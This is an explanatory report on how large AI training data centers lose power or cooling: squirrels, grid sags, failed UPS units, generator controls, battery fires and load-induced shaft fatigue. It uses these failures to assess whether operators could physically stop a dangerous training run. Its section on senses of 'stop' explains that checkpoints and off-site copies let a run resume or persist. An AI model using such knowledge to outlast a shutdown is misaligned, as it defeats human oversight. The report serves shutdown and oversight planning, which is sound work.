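# Ordinary physical failures of large AI data centers and what they imply for emergency shutdown

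## What keeps a large AI cluster running, and what does it mean to stop one?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. In recent years, companies have built very large ones for artificial intelligence, where they network many thousands of AI chips into a cluster that works on one job. A cluster can occupy one site or span several. The most demanding job is a frontier training run, a months-long computation that produces one of the most capable AI models.

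The computers in a data center can stop because an animal gets into electrical equipment, a storm brings down a power line, or a pump or battery fails. These accidents bear on a question in AI safety, which is whether the people responsible for a training run could physically stop it if it became dangerous. The answer depends on what a cluster needs from moment to moment and on what counts as stopping it.

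### The size of one site

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, shows how much power a large AI cluster can use. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the site through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its page *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the site's IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws, at 824 megawatts (MW) on November 1, 2026, across eight buildings of 103 MW each. Oracle, which owns the chips, has confirmed the delivery of six buildings, or 618 MW; Epoch AI infers the last two from the pace of construction. The whole facility draws more because of cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Changelog* equates 200 MW of IT power at Abilene with about 300 MW for the whole facility, a ratio that would bring the full campus to roughly 1.2 gigawatts.

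The chips at the Abilene site have a combined peak performance of about 1,019,000 "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its model Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. A single building at Abilene has about eight times the combined peak performance of those 16,000 chips. The law firm Husch Blackwell, which worked on the project, describes a design in which one network connects all the chips in a building, so each building can work as one cluster.

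### From the transmission line to the chip

A small data center can take its electricity from local distribution lines. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that one needing more than 100 MW should connect to the high-voltage transmission network. A substation then lowers the voltage, and further transformers lower it again in steps. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings during training, traces the voltage from 13.8 kilovolts at the utility connection to about one volt at the processor. If the substation or a main transformer fails, the equipment behind it loses grid power, just as it would if the transmission line failed, and that part of the site has to run on its own backup.

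In a backup power system, a transfer switch moves the load (the equipment that draws electricity, or the power it draws) from one source to another, usually from the grid to generators. MEP Academy's *How Data Center Electrical Systems Work*, a trade-education page, gives 10 to 60 seconds as the typical time for generators to reach full output, after which the load moves to them. A site can then run without the grid for hours on its stored diesel, or for days if trucks bring more, but only if the generators start and the transfer switch works. One vendor's guide, Flexential's *Data center tier comparison chart*, lists a 12-hour fuel supply.

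Until then, an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, carries the load. It has a converter that turns alternating current into direct current, a battery, and a second converter that turns it back. In an "online" UPS, power passes through both converters all the time, so the battery can take over without a gap. A "standby" UPS stays out of the path until it detects a disturbance. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the UPS in a traditional data center typically works for only a few seconds before the generators take over, and that AI sites need systems that last longer. If the generators or the transfer switch fail, a site with the usual kind of UPS has only seconds or minutes of power left.

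Losing the UPS is harmless as long as the grid stays stable and power can bypass the failed unit. Without a bypass, or if the grid falters at the same time, the chips lose power almost immediately. The capacitors near the chips smooth fluctuations lasting milliseconds but cannot supply power through an outage.

Power distribution units and overhead conductors carry power from the UPS to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in the rack and regulators on the circuit boards make the last conversions. *EasyRider* puts the peak for a conventional rack at about 30 kilowatts, while Mughees and colleagues give 190 to 230 kilowatts for Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72. The conventional layout has no sizeable battery beyond the UPS, so when a distribution unit fails, its racks lose power immediately unless a second path also feeds them. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*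 (2026) describes newer designs in which racks have their own battery units, which remove the need for a central UPS and could save about 10% of the energy consumed in power delivery.

*An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025), by Crusoe, the company that built the campus, describes a direct connection to the Texas grid, with natural gas turbines as the eventual backup instead of the usual diesel engines. Turbines can run for as long as gas reaches them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes the site's supply in the spring of 2026 as a mix of on-site gas and grid power, so the turbines were not only a backup at that point.

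### From the chip to the outdoor air

Nearly all the electricity a chip consumes turns into heat, and a second chain of equipment has to carry that heat out of the building. Older data centers blow chilled air through the servers. AI chips run too hot for this to work well, so most large AI sites bring liquid to the chip. *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers* (Grizzel, 2026) compares this to a car's cooling system, in which coolant picks up heat at the engine, releases it at the radiator and goes round again.

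A large facility usually has two loops of cooling liquid. The chip loop runs through cold plates, which are metal plates mounted on the processors. A coolant distribution unit pumps this liquid and contains a heat exchanger that transfers the heat to the second loop, which carries facility water. The unit's purpose is to keep the two loops separate, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. The facility water then flows to chillers, large refrigeration machines that release the heat outdoors.

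Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, estimate that cold plates cover the parts that produce 70% to 80% of a server's heat, and fans usually remove the rest.

The weak point of this equipment is its cooling during a power cut. Davis and Bizo report that most data centers put their computers on UPS power but, to save money, leave the cooling system off it. When the grid fails, the chips keep running at full heat while the pumps and chillers stop until the generators are up, which can take a minute. This hardly matters in an air-cooled hall, because the room and the servers warm slowly. Liquid-cooled chips heat up faster because they produce a great deal of heat and the cold plates on top of them hold very little liquid.

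In a 2025 call for research, the American engineering society ASHRAE compared air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers. An air-cooled server has a time constant, a measure of how slowly it warms, of 5 to 10 minutes. Liquid-cooled servers at full load had to slow down about 30 seconds after the coolant stopped flowing.

| Cooling method | Time before a loss of cooling affects the chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
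| Chilled air | At least 1 minute, often several | ASHRAE |
| Cold plates with a coolant that stays liquid | Seconds | Davis and Bizo |
| Cold plates with a coolant that boils | About 30 to 60 seconds | Davis and Bizo |
| Servers submerged in a tank of coolant that stays liquid | Minutes, often tens of minutes | Davis and Bizo |

Current hardware probably has less time than the measured 30 seconds. The measurement comes from servers rated at up to 160 watts each, and ASHRAE now calls for tests at up to 1,000 watts per chip. Once the time runs out, the chips throttle, or slow down to produce less heat. If that is not enough, they shut themselves off, and a fast enough temperature rise can damage them.

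Backup power for cooling equipment and stored chilled water can give operators more time before a data center overheats. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, describes simulations by the engineering consultancy Cundall of a site that loses all grid power. In one scenario with neither UPS power for the cooling equipment nor a reserve of chilled water, temperatures passed the recommended limits within seconds. Putting the pumps and fans on UPS power delayed the rise. Tanks of chilled water helped most and kept the liquid-cooled design within its limits throughout.

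If only the chillers fail and the pumps keep running, overheating takes longer, because the water already in the pipes can absorb heat for a while. Crusoe says the initial fill at Abilene is one million gallons per building. If all that water mixed evenly, 103 MW of heat would warm it by one degree Celsius about every two and a half minutes. This is idealized, and Wild notes that the parts of a loop closest to the load warm up sooner than the rest. Still, it suggests that such a building could run for minutes without chillers, compared with only seconds without pumps.

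The city's water supply matters least, because the cooling loop at Abilene is sealed and Crusoe expects to replace only about 12,625 gallons per building each year. A data center that cools by evaporating water, however, needs a constant supply.

### Spare equipment

Since any of these parts can fail, operators install more of them than they need. The industry calls this redundancy and uses N for the amount of equipment that the full load requires. An N+1 site has one spare unit, such as a fifth generator when four can carry the load. A 2N site has two of each critical piece of electrical equipment, so any one can fail or be serviced without affecting the computers, according to the generator maker Caterpillar.

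Operators often describe a whole site by its Tier, a rating from the Uptime Institute, an organization that certifies data centers. Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* defines four:

- Tier I has basic capacity only, and the whole site must shut down for maintenance.
- Tier II adds spare components, but a failure in the distribution path still affects the site.
- Tier III lets staff take any component or path out of service on a planned basis without interrupting operations. An unplanned equipment failure or an operator's mistake can still cause an outage.
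- Tier IV keeps operating through any individual equipment failure or break in a distribution path.

AI training sites fall at different points on this scale. A training run has no customers waiting on it from second to second, which weakens the case for paying for the higher Tiers. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that some large sites were built quickly to designs resembling cryptocurrency mines, with relatively little protection, though more recent evidence points towards Tier III.

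### What a training run is, and what a checkpoint saves

An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Training finds good values for these weights. In each step, the chips process different portions of the data, calculate how the weights should change, and combine their results before they all move on to the next step. Because the chips have to wait for one another, a fault in one can hold up the entire job. Mughees and colleagues describe typical runs as using thousands of chips at or near full power for several days to several months.

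The memory that the chips work in loses its contents when the power goes off, so the software regularly saves a copy of the run's state, called a checkpoint, to permanent storage. A checkpoint normally contains the model's weights, other values that the training method uses to decide the next adjustment, and a record of how far the run has got. The operator can resume from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. Another cluster with suitable hardware and software could resume from the same files. Mughees and colleagues list checkpoint writes among the pauses that can drop a facility's power draw from near its maximum towards 20% to 25% within seconds.

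Running a model requires only its weights and the software to run them, which is less than continuing to train it requires. Every checkpoint is therefore also a usable copy of the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved.

### Four senses of "stop"

People use "stop" for outcomes that differ a great deal in how long they last and how much they remove.

*Interrupting* a run means causing a pause that ends by itself. Donnellan and colleagues note that training sites repeatedly stop and restart their runs because components fail. Where the restart is automatic, the software loads the last checkpoint and resumes the run.

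*Halting* a run means stopping it until someone restarts it. If a cooling failure shuts down a building, staff may have to repair the pumps, check the servers and launch the job again before the run can continue.

To *hold* a run is to enforce the stop over time. If a government ordered a developer to suspend a run for six months, for example, someone would have to switch off the cluster and then make sure that nobody restarted the run during that time, either there or at another site with a copy of the checkpoint.

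*Eliminating* a model means removing every usable copy of it. A developer would have to find and delete every checkpoint, every backup and any copies on other companies' machines.

An accident normally causes only an interruption or a halt. A power cut or a broken pump leaves the chips without electricity or cooling, but the checkpoints remain in storage and the operator still wants to resume the run. Even a fire that destroyed all the storage at a site would not affect any copies kept elsewhere.

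## How often do data centers fail, and from what causes?

Nobody has a complete record of data center outages, because some stay confidential. The best statistics come from an annual global survey of operators by Uptime Institute, the organization behind the Tier ratings. In the 2025 survey, half of the operators reported an impactful outage in the previous three years (Donnellan et al.), down from 74% in 2020.

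| Survey year | Operators answering | Share with an impactful outage in the past three years | Implied outages per operator per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 494 | 74% | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 730 | 69% | 0.39 |
| 2022 | 730 | 60% | 0.31 |
| 2023 | 781 | 55% | 0.27 |
| 2024 | 768 | 53% | 0.25 |
| 2025 | 754 | 50% | 0.23 |

The rates in the last column follow from the shares if outages occur independently and at the same constant rate, *r* per year, for every operator. The probability of no outage in three years is then e^(−3*r*). Setting this to 50% gives *r* = (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23, which is about one outage every four years. Dividing 50% by three would give 0.17, which is too low because some operators had more than one outage. Some operators are also more prone to outages than others, so the true average is probably somewhat above 0.23.

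This rate is per operator, and the rate per site is lower for any company with several sites. Uptime asked whether the respondent's organization had had an outage, so a company with 20 data centers would answer yes if one of them had failed. If every respondent ran ten sites, 0.23 outages a year per operator would mean 0.023 per site, or one every 43 years. Donnellan and colleagues still describe the decline as "on a per-site basis", which is fair if the average respondent had at least as many sites in 2025 as in 2020.

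The fall since 2020 is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the latest change, from 53% to 50%, could be, because a random sample of 750 operators has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. Operators also choose whether to answer, which could bias the results in ways the margin of error doesn't cover. Donnellan and colleagues say that answers can also vary with the respondent's role, and they rate the accuracy of their surveys as "fair/good".

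Most of the outages were small, even though the survey calls them impactful. Uptime asked operators to grade their worst outage of the three years on a five-point scale. About 73% of the operators that had an outage chose the two lowest grades, "negligible" and "minimal", while 10% chose "serious" or "severe", compared with 9% a year earlier. Since half of the operators had no outage at all, about one operator in 20 had a serious or severe one. Under the same assumptions as before, each operator would have one serious or severe outage in nearly 60 years.

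These grades measure consequences for customers, finances, reputation and safety, not how much equipment shut down or for how long. A power failure that stopped a training cluster for a day could get a low grade if no customer noticed and the operator lost little money. The small share of outages graded severe is therefore weak evidence about how often computers physically stop.

### What causes the outages

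Power problems are the most common cause. In the 2025 survey, 45% of respondents named power as the primary cause of their latest impactful outage. None of the other categories, which included cooling, networks, IT systems, fire and fire suppression, exceeded 14%. Power's share was 54% in 2024, and Donnellan and colleagues suggest that investment in electrical equipment and monitoring may explain part of the fall. But only 96 operators answered this question, and the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the share may not have fallen.

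The share of outages caused by fire suppression systems was six percentage points higher than in 2024. More data centers now have these systems, and some of the systems go off by accident. Donnellan and colleagues consider sensitive smoke detectors with water sprinklers the most effective combination against battery fires, but note that it may also cause more precautionary shutdowns than some alternatives.

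A second Uptime survey, from February and March 2026, gives a different ranking because it covers any interruption to an IT service, including those that begin outside the data center. Network problems were the most common answer, and power accounted for just over a fifth of answers. The survey of data center outages is more useful for understanding physical shutdown, because a power failure turns the computers off, while a broken cable can cut customers off from a service whose computers are still running.

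In the 2026 survey, 129 respondents also reported the most common root causes of their power-related outages, giving up to three answers each. The most common answers were failures of three parts of the backup system: the UPS (39%), the transfer switch (34%) and generators (28%).

This ranking partly reflects how Uptime assigns causes. Uptime assumes that a resilient data center can supply its own power, so it does not expect a grid failure to be the primary cause of an outage. If a storm or an animal cuts off grid power and the generators fail to start, Uptime would probably classify the outage as a generator failure. The survey therefore shows which equipment failed to protect the computers, but not how often weather or wildlife triggered the outage.

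Human error is even harder to separate from the other causes. Of 220 respondents to the 2026 survey, 92% said it had contributed to their significant, serious or severe outages, and they split almost evenly between calling its contribution minor, moderate and major. The most common form was staff not following procedures, which 59% of respondents to a related question selected. In the 2025 survey, 87% of the 98 operators who answered said better management, processes or configuration would have prevented their outage.

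These answers were given in hindsight, when almost any failure can look preventable. In Uptime's older data, human error played some part in two-thirds to four-fifths of major outages, which is high but clearly below 92%. Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, so if a technician makes a mistake while servicing a UPS and the unit later fails, the outage normally counts as a power failure.

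An outage at the data center company CyrusOne in late 2025 shows how hard it can be to assign a failure a single cause. Donnellan and colleagues list it as a cooling failure, but it began with a procedural error during maintenance, which caused a chiller to fail. The outage lasted 11 hours and disrupted trading systems at CME, which runs financial exchanges. Researchers at Texas A&M University found a similar overlap in the causes of fires. Texas A&M Engineering's *chemical engineers fight data center fires* (2026) gives the example of a battery installation mistake that leads to an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge through the air, and then to a fire. Such an event could count as human error, an electrical fault or a fire.

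*Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) quotes Uptime's research director, Andy Lawrence, as predicting that failures will increasingly come from interactions between systems instead of from a single weak point. Percentages for "primary causes" would then become less informative.

### A falling rate and a rising count

In October 2026, *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, a report from the trade publisher Data Center Dynamics (DCD), seemed to contradict Uptime's good news. It drew on the Energy Incident Register, a public list of accidents at energy facilities and data centers. According to ServerNews, a Russian trade outlet that relayed the numbers in *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026), the register listed 8 data center incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026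 up to the time of the report. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 24.

Both trends can hold at once because Uptime estimates the rate of incidents per site, while the register counts total incidents. If 1,000 data centers each have a 5% chance of an incident per year, we would expect 50 incidents a year. If the industry then grows to 2,000 data centers and the chance falls to 4%, we would expect 80.

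The industry is growing quickly enough that the total number of outages could have risen even though the rate per operator fell. The Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration* cites a forecast by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that American data centers will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, up from 176 in 2023, which is growth of 13% to 27% a year. Electricity use is only a rough guide to the number of sites, since new sites tend to be larger. But the implied rate of outages per operator fell by only about 8% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, so even moderate growth in the number of sites could have outweighed the drop.

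However, industry growth cannot explain the whole increase in the register, because growth of a quarter in a year would not by itself lead to two and a half times as many incidents.

Part of the apparent surge comes from gaps in the register's older records. At the time of the DCD report, the register listed 93 data center incidents since 2010, 47 of them from 2024 or later. According to ServerNews, the total soon rose to 174, but only 50 of those were from 2024 or later, so nearly all the additions were older incidents. They raised the average for 2010 to 2023 from about three incidents a year to almost nine. The 8 incidents first listed for 2024 were in line with the revised average.

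Even if all three of the recent additions belonged to 2024, the count would still have risen from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025. But these numbers are small, and they depend on press coverage. The register's editors write entries from public reporting and describe them as "descriptive, not investigative". The Energy Incident Register's *Viking windfarm offline after Kergord converter station fault* (2026), for example, relies on a single article. More press interest in data centers would produce more entries even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

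The two sources also cover different events and different years. Of the register's first 93 incidents, 52 were fires or cases of overheating, whereas Uptime's surveys cover outages from any cause. Uptime carried out its latest annual survey in the second quarter of 2025, before most of the incidents in the register's increase, so a rise in fires since then could not have affected the 50% figure.

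Fires may be becoming more frequent. Donnellan and colleagues report a gradual increase in major data center fires in recent years and call lithium-ion batteries in UPS systems a clear contributing factor, though they think the rapid construction of new sites may explain part of the increase. In the register, UPS systems and battery rooms were involved in 22 of the first 93 incidents and backup generators in 15, while the reports on 53 incidents did not identify the equipment. Since fires cause a small share of all outages, they could become more frequent at each site while the overall outage rate kept falling. Neither source is good enough to show whether that is happening.

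### The outages that go unrecorded

Uptime also keeps a database of publicly reported outages, with 109 to 122 entries for each year from 2020 to 2025. Its limits matter especially for AI training. Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of such public reports as "poor" and use them mainly to follow trends. They exclude negligible outages and failures that end users did not notice, and they say that even a major fire in a data center that has not yet opened might never appear in the database.

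Outages get noticed when they disrupt services people use. When a power failure hit Google Cloud in October 2026, customers of the digital bank Revolut had trouble withdrawing cash, making transfers and topping up their cards, according to Digital Journal's *Power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupting UK banks* (2026). Bank customers would not have noticed a power failure at a training cluster, and the developer could have restarted the run without telling anyone.

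In the public database, 55% of the outages recorded in 2025 ended within 12 hours, though the share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row. Donnellan and colleagues link the longer outages partly to cyberattacks and to damaged fiber-optic and undersea cables, which take time to repair. The durations are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a data center recovers from a failure of its own power or cooling.

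Better records exist in a confidential database where Uptime's members report incidents to one another. Donnellan and colleagues rate its accuracy as "good/very good". Most of the incidents are near misses, which the published analysis leaves out.

AI training sites are missing from the statistics because most of them opened only recently. Donnellan and colleagues do not yet analyze them separately. They consider the frequency and causes of failures at these sites poorly understood, but think the sites' size and energy use could lead to more outages. The figures for ordinary data centers offer only a rough starting point. At 0.23 outages a year, a single site would have about a 6% chance of at least one outage during a three-month training run, and most such outages would be minor.

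## How can an animal or a small electrical fault stop a site that has backup power?

An animal that causes a short circuit on the grid can usually stop a data center only if the site's backup power also fails. If the UPS and the generators both work, the computers keep running, and few people outside the site learn that anything happened.

### From a squirrel to a loss of power

In substations and on overhead lines, air gaps and insulators separate live metal from grounded metal. A squirrel on top of a transformer can touch both at once, and current flows through its body. This can start an arc, a discharge through air hot enough to conduct electricity. The arc can continue after the animal falls away and can carry far more current than the line's normal load.

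Protective relays detect the fault and trip a circuit breaker, which cuts off the faulty section. On overhead lines, the equipment often switches the line back on (recloses) after a short pause, because most arcs die out once the current stops. If the fault remains, the breaker opens again, and after a few attempts it stays open until a crew arrives. One squirrel can therefore cause several brief interruptions in a row. Utilities generally avoid automatic reclosing after a fault on a transformer or a busbar (a metal bar that connects the circuits in a substation), since a second surge of current could do more damage.

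A fault can also affect a data center whose own line is intact. Until the breaker opens, the fault draws a large current through parts of the network that other customers share, and their voltage drops. Engineers call this a voltage sag. The voltage at the point where the faulty line branches off falls to roughly *Z*ᶠ/(*Z*ₛ + *Z*ᶠ) of its normal value, where *Z*ₛ is the impedance (opposition to alternating current) between the power plants and that point, and *Z*ᶠ is the impedance from that point to the fault. If *Z*ᶠ is 1.5 times *Z*ₛ, the voltage falls to about 60% of normal.

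When the voltage drops too far, the UPS powers the computers from its battery. The control system then has to detect that the grid has failed and start the generators, which must synchronize with one another before taking the load. If any of these steps fails and nobody can fix it before the battery runs out, the computers lose power.

Sometimes only part of a site loses power. An older Google Cloud outage report describes a layout in which each generator powers a different part of each cluster, with more generators in reserve. If one generator fails, a website's other servers can take over the work, but a training run could still stop completely because its chips have to wait for one another.

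### How often animals cause outages

CyberSquirrel1, the best-known collection of animal-caused power cuts, began as a joke about cyberwar. A security specialist known as Space Rogue ran the website and mapped the outages to argue that squirrels did more damage to the grid than hackers. According to the archived dataset, *Cyber Squirrel 1* (Space Rogue, 2021), collection began in 2013 and became systematic around 2015. The data are most complete for 2017 and incomplete from 2018 onwards.

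DatacenterDynamics reported that the project, which was still running at the time, had logged 879 outages caused by squirrels, 434 by birds and 83 by snakes. Jellyfish caused another 12, mostly by getting into the water supply of power plants. Over the same period, the project counted only three attacks on physical infrastructure that it could attribute directly to people.

These numbers are far too low, because the project relied mainly on news reports. Smithsonian magazine's *Move Over Hackers, Squirrels Are the Power Grid’s Greatest Foe* notes that squirrels caused 560 outages in Montana in 2015, but the map showed only three. The comparison with hackers is also less striking than it looks, because a squirrel typically cuts power to only one neighborhood. According to Smithsonian's summary of earlier reporting, squirrels cause the most outages in the United States, but storms cause longer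 and larger ones.

Few of these outages reach a computer in a data center. In the most famous cases, squirrels caused power failures that halted trading on Nasdaq, the American stock exchange, for 82 minutes in December 1987 and 34 minutes in August 1994. A squirrel also took down half of Yahoo's data center in Santa Clara, California, according to Mike Christian, the company's head of business continuity. Data Center Knowledge, which reported his talk, adds that squirrels caused 17% of fiber-optic outages at the network company Level 3. A cut fiber leaves the computers running, but it could interrupt a training run that spans several sites.

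Such stories can make backup power seem less reliable than it is, because the outages it prevents rarely become news. If a site has four serious grid disturbances a year and its backup fails in one out of every 100, it will have an outage from this cause once every 25 years on average. Someone who read only about the outages would see the backup fail every time and would never hear of the other 99 disturbances, when it worked.

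### Two blackouts blamed on monkeys

An animal can cut power to a whole country if the grid is already fragile. In June 2016, a monkey fell onto a transformer at Gitaru, a hydroelectric station in Kenya. According to the station's owner, KenGen, the transformer tripped, which overloaded other machines there and cut supply by more than 180 MW. A national blackout followed.

Sri Lanka had a similar blackout on February 9, 2025. The energy minister told reporters that a monkey had touched a transformer, according to The Express Tribune's *Sri Lankan monkey causes blackout* (2025). The Sunday Times' *Other than tripping over monkey business, report sheds little light on blackout* (2025) describes a preliminary report by the national utility, the Ceylon Electricity Board. According to that report, utility staff at the Panadura substation found two exploded surge arrestors, which protect equipment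 from voltage spikes, and the charred remains of a monkey on the ground below.

The utility and its regulator disagreed about why a fault at one substation brought down the national grid. The utility's expert committee blamed low inertia. Inertia comes from the heavy spinning rotors in conventional power plants, which store energy that slows any change in the grid's frequency. The fault happened on a sunny Sunday with little demand, when solar panels supplied more than half of the country's electricity and few of these plants were running. *9 Feb. power outage* (Samaraweera, 2025) reports that the regulator refused to accept the committee's findings and decided to hold its own public hearing.

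Adikaram (2026), in *Lessons from Sri Lanka's 2025 Blackout*, sets out what the regulator found. The fault lowered the voltage on the 132-kilovolt network by 40%, and protective equipment cleared it in 1.1 seconds. But the grid's frequency kept falling, and the whole system collapsed about 22 seconds after the fault began. Adikaram, a director at the regulator, identifies several weaknesses:

- About 77 MW of rooftop solar power disconnected when the voltage dropped, which may have started the fall in frequency. This was roughly 5% of the estimated 1,500 MW of total generation.
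- The hydroelectric unit responsible for stabilizing the frequency raised its output by only 4 MW in the first 5.5 seconds, although it had capacity to spare.
- In a sample of 1,608 solar inverters, 41% had settings that would disconnect them at a higher frequency than the prescribed 47 hertz. As the frequency fell, more solar power dropped out.
- The grid's automatic load shedding did not remove enough demand.

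Load shedding disconnects groups of customers to bring demand back in line with supply. All five stages of load shedding operated in Sri Lanka, but the utility had last updated the scheme in 2018, before it connected more than 1,000 MW of new rooftop solar. Disconnecting a neighborhood also disconnects its solar panels. If the homes there use 10 MW and their panels produce 7 MW, disconnecting them reduces demand on the grid by only 3 MW.

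Nadeera Wijesinghe, an electrical engineer, argued in an interview with The Sunday Times that correctly configured protection would have isolated the fault before it reached the transmission network. But Adikaram says the protection operated correctly within its set limits. Both could be right if the settings allowed the fault to last too long. The Public Utilities Commission of Sri Lanka's *Direction issued under Section 18 (9) (a)* (2026) requires the utility to standardize its relay testing, improve load shedding and inspect rooftop inverters.

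The monkey's contact with the equipment therefore only triggered the blackout. The blackout is also weak evidence about data centers, because a site with working generators could have kept running. The grid was down for four and a half hours, and a typical site stores enough fuel to run for much longer.

### How backup systems fail

The October 2026 outage that disrupted Revolut began with an ordinary cable fault. Google Cloud (2026) explains that its London data center had duplicate power paths and two main grid feeds, A and B, plus a standby connection for manual use. A generator test on October 14 revealed a problem, so staff opened the breaker on feed B for repairs, which left feed A supplying the whole site. At 6:53 a.m. on October 20, an underground cable outside the site failed, and feed A lost power.

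The generators never started. The control program started them only if it detected no voltage on the incoming feeds, and its sensor for feed B was on the grid side of the open breaker. The sensor measured a normal voltage, although none of that power could reach the computers. A backup controller was available, but it ran the same program and used the same sensors. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller blocked the command for the same reason. The batteries ran out at about 7:00. Staff then restored power through the standby feed, and the computer halls had power again at 8:20.

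The second controller helped little because its failure was not independent of the first one's. If two controllers each fail to start the generators one time in 100, and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. If a shared error causes every failure, both will fail one time in 100. Spare equipment protects a site much better against a broken component than against a design mistake.

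In the Netherlands, a much smaller disturbance set off a longer outage. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on July 15, 2026, grid voltage dropped for three milliseconds, and breakers on both grid feeds tripped. Each side of the site had a diesel rotary UPS, which uses a spinning mass to carry the load while a diesel engine starts. Side B worked, but electrical components on side A failed. Three rows of servers then had to switch to power from side B. Two did, but the third overloaded a breaker and lost all power.

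The voltage drop also disabled a chiller controller, and the water pumps stopped. Construction work had made the spare cooling system unavailable. About two hours after the disturbance, the hall reached 44°C. Some machines shut down because of the heat and engineers switched off the others they could reach, so most of the hall stopped even though the fault had directly cut power to only one row.

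Google's site in Columbus, Ohio, lost grid power on March 29, 2025, and its UPS then suffered a critical battery failure, according to the company's incident report, quoted in Neowin's *Google's 'uninterruptible' power supply ironically interrupted Cloud with a six hour outage* (2025). Servers went down before the generators could take over. Engineers eventually bypassed the UPS and connected the generators directly. Google does not identify what disturbed the grid in either Ohio or the Netherlands, so an animal could have caused either outage.

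A fourth case comes from Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) describes planned electrical work on March 10, 2026, that left some equipment temporarily dependent on a UPS. The UPS ran down while staff were moving the load between feeds. An electrical anomaly then caused several transfer switches in the racks to operate incorrectly and fail. More power cuts followed over the next seven hours, some while engineers were still recovering from earlier ones.

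| Site and date | Initial event | Main equipment failures | Disruption to customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ohio, March 2025 | Loss of grid power | UPS batteries | 6 hours 10 minutes | Neowin |
| Nebius, US central region, March 2026 | Planned electrical work | Transfer switches in the racks | About 9.5 hours | Nebius |
| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | Three-millisecond voltage drop | Rotary UPS and cooling controls | 14 hours 55 minutes | Google Cloud |
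| Google, London, October 2026 | Underground cable fault | Generator controls | 6 hours 8 minutes | Google Cloud |

In three of the four cases, repairs, construction or maintenance had already weakened the site's protection. A 2N design has two of everything, but when one half is out of service, the site relies on the other. A fault that the site would normally survive can then stop it.

Backup equipment can also cause failures. Yahoo's small UPS installation in Sunnyvale, California, failed three times in five years, and Christian said, "Our UPS causes as many problems as it solves." Each additional system introduces new ways to fail, he explained, according to Data Center Knowledge. He was judging one company's equipment, and Yahoo would presumably have had more outages without a UPS. But his view fits the survey finding that UPS units, transfer switches and generators are the most common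 root causes of power outages.

The outages also lasted much longer than the power cuts. The London computer halls were without power for about 80 minutes, but most customers waited more than six hours for service. Many storage devices had shut down abruptly, and Google Cloud checked them before restarting services, to avoid losing data. At Nebius, some servers came back before the control software they needed to resume work. A training cluster could face both problems, since its operator would need working storage to load the last checkpoint and a working network to connect the chips. Such a failure would probably halt a training run for several hours.

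### Battery fires

A UPS battery fire can also stop a site. If a lithium-ion cell overheats because of damage or a short circuit, chemical reactions inside it can release more heat and make neighboring cells overheat too. This process, called thermal runaway, can continue after staff cut the electricity, so firefighters may have to cool the batteries for hours.

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were relocating UPS batteries at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center that runs computer systems for the South Korean government. The fire burned 384 battery packs, and firefighters needed about 22 hours to put it out. By the government's first count, 647 systems stopped. The fire directly damaged 96 of them, and officials shut down the other 551 as a precaution.

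The fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online storage service where civil servants kept their work files. It held about 858 terabytes of data, and the government had no backup elsewhere. This is one of the few accidents that destroyed data instead of just making it unavailable.

Fires can start with equipment other than the battery. Google Cloud (2023) reports that in April 2023 a cooling pipe leaked in a part of a Paris data center that Google did not use. Water got into a UPS room and led to a fire, which forced an evacuation and a power shutdown. The cooling and power systems were nominally separate, but they were close enough together for a leak in one to disable the other.

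### Damage from the AI load itself

At AI data centers, the computers can also wear out the equipment that powers them. During training, the chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Because they do this in unison, the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls.

These swings put mechanical stress on generators. The electrical load brakes the generator's rotor, while hot gas or steam drives the connected turbine. When the load changes, the shaft between them twists slightly and springs back. Repeated twisting can cause fatigue, the gradual growth of cracks in metal under stresses too small to break it at once.

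The timing of the swings matters as well as their size, because a shaft has natural frequencies at which it vibrates easily. The paper *DC-TORQ* (2026) warns that sustained swings near one of these frequencies can make the shaft oscillate widely. In a simple model with one natural frequency, sustained swings at exactly that frequency twist the shaft 1/(2ζ) times as far as a slow change of the same size, where ζ is the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly vibrations die away. If ζ is 0.005, the shaft twists 100 times as far. The oscillation takes dozens of cycles to build up, so repeated swings at a steady rhythm are more dangerous than a single jump.

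Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, propose a way to set limits on swings in a data center's load. They calculate how much variation in output each generator can tolerate, then estimate an "interaction factor", which relates a change in the data center's load to the resulting change in each generator's output. If a generator can tolerate swings of 6 MW and its interaction factor is 0.3, the data center's swings should stay below 20 MW. They use these limits to rank possible sites and calculate how much fluctuation to allow at each.

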